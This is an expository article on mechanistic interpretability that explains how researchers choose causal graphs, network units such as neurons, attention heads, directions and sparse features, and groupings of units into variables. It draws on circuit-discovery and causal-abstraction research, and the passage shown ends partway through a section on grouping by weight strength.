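# Choosing causal graphs and variable groupings to explain neural networks

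## What a causal graph of a neural network is, and why there is a choice

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of small numerical steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those steps (the weights) until the outputs are good enough, and no engineer decides what any single step is for. A trained network can therefore do its task well even if the people who trained it don't know how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how networks work by examining their internal parts. Many of these explanations are causal graphs, which consist of a few named variables, arrows between them, and a claim about which parts of the network each variable stands for.

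To draw a causal graph of a neural network, someone has to choose the variables, the arrows between them and the parts of the network that the variables represent. Many of the possible graphs reproduce the network's outputs, but some of those describe a calculation that the network never performs.

### The network as a graph

A trained network already comes with one graph, its computational graph. Each node is an intermediate value, and an arrow runs from one value to another when the second calculation uses the first. The arrows never form a loop, because the calculation runs from input to output. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is causally responsible for a specific behaviour. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as three equations:

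H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, Y is the output, and H₁ and H₂ are the activations, the values the network computes in its two hidden layers. Only the choice of X is random, and X determines every later value.

These equations are already a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing only the first can change what the second's rule returns. In the paper's toy example, X is a digit from 0 to 9 and Y is true when X exceeds 5. Changing X from 5 to 6 changes Y, so the causal graph has an arrow from X to Y. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. If a researcher sets Y to true, Y stays true whatever X is, so the arrow disappears.

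An ablation is an intervention that removes the information a component carries. The simplest case is setting a neuron's activation to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats ablation as a test of necessity: if the behaviour disappears when the component is ablated, the behaviour needed that component. Testing whether the component is enough by itself takes a separate experiment in which only that component is active.

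The high-level model is the small causal model that a researcher offers as an explanation of a network. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab gives a small example. A network takes three numbers, passes them through three hidden neurons L₁, L₂ and L₃, and outputs the sum of the inputs without error. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two inputs to get S₁, keeps the third as w, and then adds S₁ and w. On the inputs 1, 3 and 5, this high-level model computes S₁ = 4 and outputs 9. If a researcher instead sets S₁ to 9, the output becomes 14.

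To turn that into a claim about the network, the researcher needs a grouping, which assigns network parts to variables. Here, L₃ stands for S₁, L₁ stands for w, and L₂ stands for nothing. The researcher can then test the hypothesis by setting L₃ to the value that stands for 9. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should output 14 as well. Researchers usually copy such a value from a run on another input, which is called an interchange intervention. A grouping also needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into values of the high-level variables. For example, if L₃ held twice the sum of the first two inputs, the map would halve it.

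The number of possible groupings grows very fast with the number of neurons. If each variable must get at least one neuron and any neuron may go unused, there are twelve ways to group three neurons into two variables, and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to group a hundred. The Stanford post calls the set of alignments to test "astronomically large", and that set covers only one high-level model. The researcher could have started from a different model, such as one that adds the last two inputs first.

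### Two graphs that explain nothing

The smallest possible graph for a network that adds three numbers has a single node, which takes the three numbers and outputs their sum. This graph predicts every output correctly, but it has no internal variables, so no experiment on the network's internals could contradict it. It fits a network that adds the first two inputs first exactly as well as one that starts with the last two. Methods that only compare inputs with outputs give no more detail than this graph. Geiger and colleagues describe these methods as abstraction to a chain of two variables.

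The largest graph has a node for every neuron, and it contains no errors either. But *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on individual neurons reveals a causal link to all downstream neurons, so the experiment merely reproduces the network's architecture. This is unsurprising, because one neuron is by definition a parent of another if changing it makes even a slight difference in some situation. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million arrows between them. A network trained to translate would have much the same arrows as a network of the same shape trained to play chess, because the two differ almost entirely in their weights.

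In a sense, then, the low-level causal facts about a network are known from the start. Geiger and colleagues agree, but add that these facts do not give people any understanding of the principles behind the network's behaviour. They place the useful explanations at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between a system's physical details and its observable behaviour.

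Any graph at that level leaves things out, and *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a forum post, borrows two terms from mathematics for the main ways of doing so. A subset explanation covers one piece of the network in full detail and leaves out the rest. A quotient explanation covers the whole network coarsely, by grouping many parts together. The post's example of a subset explanation is the work on how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks out the indirect object of a sentence. That work describes a few components in detail on a very narrow set of inputs. The post's example of a quotient explanation is the familiar claim that the early layers of an image network detect curves and other simple shapes, which later layers combine into objects. A single research project can mix the two kinds, and they converge as the subset covers more of the network and the quotient's groups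 get smaller.

A huge number of possible graphs lie between these two useless extremes, so a researcher must still decide how much of the network to cover and in how much detail.

### Why recorded activations do not settle the arrows

Recording a neural network's activations on many inputs and fitting a Bayesian network to them can still leave a choice of graphs. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents. Multiplying the tables together gives the joint probability of all the variables. With two variables, rain and a wet pavement, the joint probability is P(rain) × P(wet given rain), which equals P(wet) × P(rain given wet). Two graphs are therefore valid, one with an arrow from rain to wet pavement and one with the arrow reversed.

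*Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, another forum post, works through a larger example with invented data on four variables: rain, a sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement. The standard procedure adds the variables one at a time in some order. For each new variable, it finds the smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to the new one, then draws arrows from that set to the new variable. Suppose the order is wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain.

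- Wet comes first and has no parents.
- Sprinkler is not independent of wet (the two occur together on about 12% of days, where independence would give under 5%), so it gets an arrow from wet.
- Slippery depends on wet, and once wet is known the sprinkler adds nothing. It gets one arrow, from wet.
- Rain needs both wet and sprinkler as parents.

If its arrows are read as causes, this graph has wet pavement and sprinklers both causing rain, which is absurd. The order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery gives the sensible graph, in which rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement and the wetness makes it slippery. The procedure made no error with the first order. It only draws arrows from earlier variables to later ones, so it could not draw one from rain to wet when wet came first and rain last. Both graphs encode the same joint distribution, including the one-quarter probability of rain.

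The two graphs give different predictions when someone acts, for example by laying a tarpaulin over the pavement to keep it dry. In the sensible graph, the chance of rain stays at one quarter. In the absurd graph, "wet" has no parents, so forcing the pavement dry has the same effect as learning that it is dry, and the chance of rain drops sharply.

There is a good statistical argument against the absurd graph. It needs nine probabilities where the sensible one needs eight, because rain and the sprinkler are independent in the data and the absurd graph can reproduce that only through a coincidence among its probabilities. Most algorithms that learn causal graphs from observation build on this argument. They assume that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph, not from coincidence. This assumption is called faithfulness, and *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) describes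 it as fundamental to such methods. Interpretability researchers use the same word for something else, how closely an explanation matches a network.

Even under this assumption, several graphs can fit the same data. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B. Models that agree on everything a passive observer could record are observationally equivalent, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a version of this for the case where some combinations of values never appear in the data. Their bound depends on the two models that fit the data but disagree most about the effects of interventions. In the worst case, any method that learns from observation alone has an expected error under intervention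 of at least half that disagreement, and this minimum does not fall to zero as the data grow.

Their experiment shows that perfect scores on held-out data can fail to reveal how a network responds to edited inputs. They trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which hue-based labels disagreed with them.

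### Activations are deterministic, and interventions are cheap

Each activation inside a neural network is an exact function of the input, with none of the noise that affects rain and sprinklers. This lack of noise undermines the statistical tests that the algorithms rely on.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) shows the failure on three variables, X → Y → Z, where Y is an exact function of X. The PC algorithm, a standard method, deletes the link between two variables whenever it finds that they are independent given some of the other variables. Because X determines Y, Y adds no information about Z once X is known, so the algorithm deletes the link between Y and Z even though Y causes Z. X also adds no information about Z once Y is known, so the algorithm correctly deletes the link between X and Z, which leaves Z connected to nothing.

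Asiaee's small network has this form. H₁ determines H₂, so the test that conditions on H₁ removes the link between H₂ and the output, even though the network computes the output only from H₂. If a researcher includes the input among the variables and conditions on it, every activation becomes a constant and no variable appears to depend on any other.

Tests that condition on a few neurons may still give sensible answers, because one neuron seldom determines the value of another. Grouping can also help. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that the no-coincidence assumption can hold between groups even when exact relations among the parts of a group violate it inside that group. The benefit is limited in a neural network, because a group that includes a whole layer usually determines the next layer completely. Some algorithms are built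 to detect deterministic relations, but according to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), the earlier ones still recover the graph only up to a class of equivalent graphs, which is the problem described earlier.

*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) presents ENCO, a learning method that uses data from interventions and so does not strictly need the assumption that determinism violates. Such data are expensive or impossible to get in most sciences, but getting them from a neural network takes only one more run of a program. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, because a researcher can read and overwrite any activation in a network "with perfect precision and accuracy", and can repeat the run as often as computing resources allow.

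The two kinds of evidence can also disagree about a single neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons in language models in two ways. The causal score is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when the neuron's output is set to zero. The correlational score sorts the neuron's recorded activations into eight bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about which of two classes the prompt belongs to. The rankings can differ because the correlational score doesn't use the model's answer. For example, if L₂ in the adding network held the full sum but its connection to the output had a weight of zero, its recorded activation would match the output perfectly, yet ablating it would not change the output.

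A graph fitted to recorded activations can still be a useful source of hypotheses, but researchers need to intervene on the network, either while learning the graph or afterwards, before they interpret its arrows as causes.

### Are Bayesian networks easier to understand?

People who want a causal graph of a neural network assume that graphs of named variables are easier to understand than neural networks. The forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* disagrees, arguing that such graphs only seem easier because of their labels. Replacing "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings changes neither the mathematics nor the behaviour of the model, and the same graph could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Interpretability has to connect an internal quantity to something in the world, which is as hard for an unlabelled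 node in a Bayesian network as for a neuron. The post also suggests that labels do harm, since a reader who sees "sprinkler" on a node thinks its meaning is already settled.

A reviewer of the post agrees with its point but not its title. If a task takes 5 unlabelled parameters with a probabilistic program and 5,000 with deep learning, the probabilistic program is plainly easier to understand. But if it takes a trillion with one and a quadrillion with the other, neither is easy to understand. Defenders of graphical models have other reasons too. In a model built by hand, the labels are part of the content because they record what the builders meant and how they measured it. And whoever runs a Bayesian network knows which procedure produces its answers, whereas in a trained neural network the procedure is one of the things to discover.

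Much of the disagreement comes from whether the models are compared at equal size or at equal performance. At equal size, the post has the better case, since a neural network's computational graph is itself a directed graph without loops, and a billion nodes are unreadable even when drawn as a graph. At equal performance, everything depends on how much smaller the probabilistic model could be, and the reviewer judges what is plausible without giving a measured example. One could also force the neural network itself into a tidier form, but *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* says that a gentle push towards sparsity leaves the network about as messy as before, while useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient in computing power. It adds that some setting in between may work.

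A high-level model is readable because it is small and its variables have names. But a small model leaves out detail, and a name such as "sum of the first two inputs" is a claim about L₃ that needs its own evidence.

### What to fix before judging a graph

Whether a graph is a good explanation has no answer until the researcher has settled four things.

The first step is to choose the behaviour the graph should explain, which is a particular output or a feature of the output. In a language model, this might be the difference between the scores of two candidate names, and the graph would ignore everything else the model could have written.

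Whether a graph passes its tests also depends on the set of inputs. If the third number is always zero in the test data, a graph of the adding network that omits w passes every test on those data but fails as soon as the number changes.

The choice of permitted interventions matters just as much. Asiaee expresses the fidelity of an explanation as one minus the average disagreement between the network and the high-level model under matching interventions. Calculating that average requires specifying how often each input and each intervention occurs. In one common set-up, the experimenter replaces each high-level variable with probability p. The changes are mostly mild at p = 0.1 and severe at p = 0.5, so results at the two settings support different claims about the same graph. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret or compare with other scores unless its intervention distribution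 is reported.

Finally, the choice depends on what the graph will be used for. A computation has many possible abstractions, and *Research agenda*, a post on formalising them, treats which are most useful as relative to a specific purpose. The Stanford post lists questions people ask about a deployed network, such as whether it is robust to certain inputs, treats groups fairly, or is safe to release. In the adding network, a graph with just w and the output is enough for someone who only needs to know that the network never ignores its third input, but someone who plans to edit how it combines the first two also needs S₁ and the right grouping for it.

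With these settled, the researcher chooses the units, the smallest parts of the network that the analysis will treat as single things, and groups them into variables. The researcher then proposes a graph by hand or learns one from the network, and tests it with interventions. Whether the graph passes depends partly on how flexible an alignment map the researcher allows. Since a wrong or overly coarse graph can pass, the researcher next looks for what the tests missed and refines the graph where it explains only some of the inputs. Often several graphs remain, and the researcher must choose among them and work out how much the chosen one establishes.

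## Choosing the units: neurons, attention heads, directions or features

A causal graph can only contain variables built from parts of the network that the researcher treats separately. If those parts are whole layers, the graph cannot separate two calculations that happen side by side in the same layer. Using single neurons instead may require hundreds of nodes to explain the network's answer to one question.

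Most of the evidence on this choice comes from transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position by itself. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

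r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ and m⁽ⁱ⁾ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks. An attention block consists of several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons.

### Layers, attention heads and MLP blocks

The architecture already divides the network into layers, so researchers don't have to search for these units. Layers are useful for finding where some information becomes available. A researcher copies the residual stream at one layer and one token position from another run, then checks whether the answer changes. Copying the stream at every position is uninformative, because the later layers take only the stream as input and the output becomes that of the other run.

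Attention heads and MLP blocks are the usual units in published circuits. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each. That makes 234 components, few enough for a researcher to ablate each one separately. But a circuit built from these units doesn't show what happens inside each one, and a single MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons.

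Sometimes the software sets the units. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of circuit-search algorithms in which ACDC always works on whole components, while IBCircuit uses single neurons by default.

### Why parts of the architecture may not match functions

Training rewards correct outputs but doesn't force a head or a neuron to do only one job. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits of six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, and found that all six shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One head gave the marker at the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. A researcher who studied only arithmetic might label one of those two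 "find the numbers to add", which would be too narrow.

A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024, *A is for Absorption*).

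Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three concepts, only one of which is present at a time. It could use the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in three evenly spaced directions. The first neuron then responds to all three concepts and the second responds to two, so neither neuron stands for a single concept, even though the three activation patterns are distinct.

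Larger networks also spread one function over many neurons. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They grouped six neurons, in layers 3 to 20, under the concept "capital". Another group of three neurons promotes the answer "Austin", but one of the three has the automatically generated description "words ending in 'un'". That neuron probably does more than its group's label suggests.

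### Single neurons, and units of several sizes

Neurons also come free with the architecture, but there are a great many of them. The five main models in Li and Subramani's study have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons each, too many to ablate one at a time. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects together. They run the network on an original input x and an altered input x′, and give each neuron v the score

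(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂M/∂v

Here M is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of "is" and "are". The derivative ∂M/∂v is the rate at which M changes with the neuron's activation, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron.

This estimate can be poor where M curves. EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations during the backward pass only.

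A single search can also cover large and small units together. In the method of Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, every attention block, MLP block, head and neuron has a gate g between 0 and 1. The unit passes on

g × (value on the original input) + (1 − g) × (value on the altered input)

Training adjusts all the gates at once to minimise

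(1 − λ) × (mismatch with the full network + task errors) + λ × (penalty for open gates)

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, each gate is rounded to 0 or 1, and closing a block's gate also closes the gates of everything inside it.

Haider and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with three tasks: picking the indirect object, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and completing a year so that a war ends after it starts. The method removed 50–75% of the MLP blocks and 60–91% of the MLP neurons. In the year task, it removed layers 2 to 5 completely.

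Two earlier methods, edge attribution patching and Edge Pruning, removed no MLP blocks or MLP neurons in any task. A third, DiscoGP, removed at most 17% of either. The neuron-level comparison is somewhat unfair, because the first two methods only cut connections between whole components, and Haider and colleagues count a unit as removed only if it is cut off from the rest.

The smaller circuits kept their accuracy, at 95.8%, 98.4% and 99.2% on the three tasks, against 95.2%, 98.8% and 97.0% for Edge Pruning. However, Edge Pruning stayed closer to the full network's output probabilities on every task. On the indirect-object task, its KL divergence (a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions) was 0.169, against 0.466 for the multi-size method. The gap was similar for pronouns and almost vanished for years. That loss might be acceptable when only the right answer matters, but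 not when the goal is to explain the whole output distribution.

The new method took 350 seconds and used 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33.4 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. It produces a list of units without arrows between them, so the researcher still has to find out which units feed into which.

### What merging token positions loses

An attention head runs at every token position, so a researcher can treat it as one unit or as a separate unit at each position. Automatic searches commonly sum a component's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors this causes.

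When a connection's scores are summed across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. A connection that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another has a total of 5, so it ranks below a connection that scores 10 once and 0 elsewhere. Small scores can also add up, so a connection that scores 3 at each of fifty positions has a total of 150 and ranks above one that scores 100 at the only position where the calculation takes place.

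Haklay and colleagues measured both effects on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When they ranked connections with and without allowing cancellation, 17.1% of the entries in the top 1% differed, compared with only 3.9% when they repeated one ranking method on different subsets of the data. For the piling-up of small scores, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Merging positions also hides where information comes from. When an attention head at a later position reads from an earlier one, a query from the later position and a key from the earlier one together set how much attention the earlier position gets. The value is the content the head copies from the earlier position. To score each connection between positions separately, Haklay and colleagues replace the query, key or value with its counterpart from an altered input, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change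 by the gradient.

On the year-completion task, their circuits matched the faithfulness of merged circuits with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction comes from how the circuits are built, since a merged circuit must keep a connection at every position even if it matters at only one.

Treating each token position as a separate unit is easy when every example follows the same template, but in ordinary text the role of the fifth token, for instance, varies from sentence to sentence. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each input into labelled spans, so that "war" in one example and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write and apply the labels.

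For the year task, the model at first put all four digits of the starting year into one span. When it was also given the tokens that most influenced the network under study, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed spans did. The circuits found with its spans were then about as faithful as those found with human-designed spans. The method still requires every example to have the same spans in the same order, which rules out much natural text.

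### Linear directions

If a network stores concepts in superposition, directions are better candidates for units than neurons. A direction is a vector w of length one, and its value on an input is the dot product of w with the activation vector. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and activations (2, 1), the value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A neuron is the special case in which w has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

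A common way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. Chanin and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 2B to identify the first letter of a token. Each letter's probe gave a direction in the residual stream, and no sparse autoencoder they tested had features that performed as well as the probes.

Probes need labelled examples, and they find only the concepts that a researcher thought to label. They also rely on correlation, so a probe can find information that the network holds but never uses, as in the earlier case of a disconnected L₂. To check whether the network uses a direction w, a researcher can remove the component of the activation a along it, replacing a with a − (a·w)w, and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can also train a direction until interchange interventions on it succeed, which fits the alignment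 map along with the unit.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small extra network that takes an activation vector a, converts it into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild the original:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc),  â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative numbers to zero (some versions use a higher threshold). Training rewards an accurate reconstruction â and penalises activity in f, so only a few entries of f are active on any input. Each entry corresponds to one direction, called a sparse feature, which researchers usually name after the texts that activate it most.

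The extra training takes a lot of computation. Li and Subramani estimated that extending their feature experiment to their other four models would require 108 autoencoders, one for each layer. The reconstruction is also incomplete. On their prompts, Gemma's autoencoders left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at a late one. Researchers usually add the missing part back as an error term to keep the network's output unchanged, but then part of the calculation goes through numbers that have no interpretation.

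Feature splitting divides one concept among several features. Chanin and colleagues found one feature in a Gemma autoencoder that was active on tokens beginning with lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". They don't regard this as a serious problem, since both features are easy to find. A researcher making a graph about spelling could group the two into one variable.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma autoencoder, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085 was active on variants of "short" and also supplied the information about their first letter. Its direction was about a fifth as close to the probe for "S" as that of feature 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 had a large effect on the model's ability to name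 the first letter, but the effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours keeping the "S" feature inactive on this word.

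Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only in the presence of another, more general one, the feature for the general concept did not activate when both were present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity was not enough to fix it.

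Absorption leads to wrong conclusions about which variables in a causal graph matter. If a researcher builds the variable "starts with S" from feature 6510 alone, ablating it on "short" does nothing, and the researcher could easily conclude that the network doesn't use the first letter there.

### Consistent circuits or specific ones

Li and Subramani asked how much circuits vary between examples of one task and between different tasks. They used the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

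For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task's circuit. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is set to zero.

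| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Mean specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components are therefore consistent within a task but barely specific to it, while circuits of neurons are the reverse. The result held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

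Much of the overlap between tasks in the Gemma models follows from the small number of MLP blocks. A circuit containing ten percent of Gemma's components has 24 of them, and under EAP-IG almost all of these were MLP blocks. Gemma has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two circuits made up of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22. This can't explain the whole result, because attention heads made up between half and three-quarters of each circuit in the Llama and Qwen models, and the specificity gap was still close to zero.

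Li and Subramani also found a partial explanation for the low reuse of neurons when they repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B with sparse features, which behaved much like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and the specificity gaps were 28.3% and 29.7% of baseline accuracy. On the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A graph of the whole task could still have a single variable for "the name to output" if that variable included the different units used for different names.

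Two circuits that share few connections can also perform the same calculation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family of small research models. The circuits, which copy sequences of common or rare tokens, contained different connections, but circuits found on one kind of token generally worked on the others. The study used heads and MLP blocks as units and did not test features inside them. Low overlap among neuron circuits is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and the ablation results are better evidence that neuron circuits are specific.

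Which components end up in a circuit also depends heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which is lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A claim about which components make up a circuit should therefore name the method that selected them. The study covers models of up to four billion parameters and tasks with short answers, so the results may differ for larger models or longer tasks.

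### Are neurons as good as features?

Superposition is the main argument for using features as units. If concepts don't correspond to individual neurons, a circuit of neurons should need many more units than a circuit of features, and earlier comparisons seemed to confirm this. Arora and colleagues argue that those comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place.

An MLP block computes its neuron activations by applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes the activations into the block's output. The nonlinear step gives individual neurons a special role that individual numbers in the output lack. Earlier work took its units from the output, and switching to the activations made circuits about 100 times smaller.

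Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentence openings such as "The parents", which calls for "are". They chose the highest-scoring units on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. Their measure of faithfulness was

(M(circuit) − M(nothing)) / (M(full network) − M(nothing))

where M is the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. M(circuit) is its value when every unit outside the circuit is replaced by its average activation, and M(nothing) is its value when every unit is. A perfect circuit scores 1, and removing that circuit from the network should bring the same measure down to 0.

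With RelP, about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, and the neuron circuits were as sparse as the feature circuits. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits remained somewhat less sparse than the feature circuits. The claim therefore depends on both the scoring method and where the neurons are measured.

A graph with few nodes can still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues also selected the arrows, starting from 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 arrows to get above 80% faithfulness. In the Dallas example, the search returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except the one for "state". They write that clustering neurons is a problem that still needs a principled solution.

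Li and Subramani's feature experiment may favour features less than it seems to, because the way they selected units could produce most of the difference in circuit size. The average task circuit contained 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons, and had similar effects when ablated. But they took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, and only the top 10% of the features that differed between the original and altered inputs, of which there were 10,700 to 31,100 per example. A neuron circuit for one example therefore started with about 24,000 units, and a feature circuit with roughly 1,100 to 3,100.

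Features have other advantages. An autoencoder can split up the residual stream and the outputs of attention blocks, and Arora and colleagues don't argue for using the neuron basis there. On one task, addition, features were also much more consistent than neurons, with 41% reuse against 4%. But neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and aren't affected by absorption. Neurons are the better starting point for finding a small set of MLP units that controls a behaviour, and a researcher who trains features should show what the features add.

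### Parts of the weights

All the units so far are activations, which change with every input. A unit can also be made of weights, which stay fixed after training, so it describes a piece of the mechanism itself.

The smallest such unit is a single weight. DiscoGP, one of the earlier methods in Haider and colleagues' comparison, learns which individual weights and which connections between components to keep. The remaining weights can be hard to turn into a simple graph, because a neuron stays active unless the method removes every weight leading into it. On the indirect-object task, DiscoGP removed at most 0.1% of the MLP neurons.

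Weight decomposition uses larger pieces. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, for example

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

and treats each term as a unit. The first term measures how far the input points along v₁ and writes that amount along u₁. Such a term can involve many neurons at once, which suits a function that is spread out, and the amount it reads can serve as a variable in a causal graph.

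However, the same matrix has many decompositions. The sum above also equals u₁(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + (u₂ − u₁)v₂ᵀ, whose terms read and write different directions. The researcher therefore needs another rule to choose among them, such as preferring decompositions in which only a few terms matter on any one input. Finding terms that satisfy such a rule takes extra computation, and the rule is an assumption about how the network is organised.

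### Matching the unit to the question

A researcher can mix units in one graph, for example by using heads at particular token positions together with neurons from the MLP blocks.

| Unit | Question it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | How far into the network does this information become available? | Hides calculations that run side by side |
| Attention head or MLP block | Which large parts does this behaviour rely on across many examples? | The same parts often serve unrelated tasks |
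| MLP neuron | Which small set of parts affects this behaviour more than others? | The set varies between examples, and one neuron may respond to several concepts |
| Component at one token position | Where in the text does the calculation happen, and what does it read? | Examples must share a structure |
| Linear direction | Does the network represent this known concept, and does it use it? | Needs labels and a separate causal test |
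| Sparse feature | Which concepts are active when there is no list to start from? | Needs extra training, leaves an error and can miss cases through absorption |
| Part of the weights | Which piece of the mechanism stays the same on every input? | The same weights have many possible decompositions |

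## Grouping units into variables

Single neurons and sparse features are usually too small to serve as variables in a readable graph, so researchers have to decide which ones to group together. They commonly group units that have strong weights between them, respond to the same inputs, have the same effect on the output, or exchange a lot of information with each other and little with the rest of the network. These criteria can produce different groups in the same network.

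### Strong weights

Suppose each neuron is a point and each weight is a line, drawn thicker for a larger weight. A good grouping has thick lines inside groups and thin lines between them. The normalised cut measures this as

Ncut = Σ cut(g) / vol(g), summed over the groups g

Here cut(g) is the total weight of the lines that leave group g, and vol(g) is the total from adding up the weights of all the lines at each member, so a line inside the group counts twice.

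Suppose four neurons in a row, a–b–c–d, have weights of 5, 1 and 5 between neighbours. Splitting the row in the middle cuts a weight of 1, and each half has a volume of 11, so Ncut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. Splitting off neuron a alone gives 5/5 + 5/17, or about 1.29, which is much worse. Without the division by volume, the cut with the lowest total weight in a large network would often split off one weakly connected neuron.

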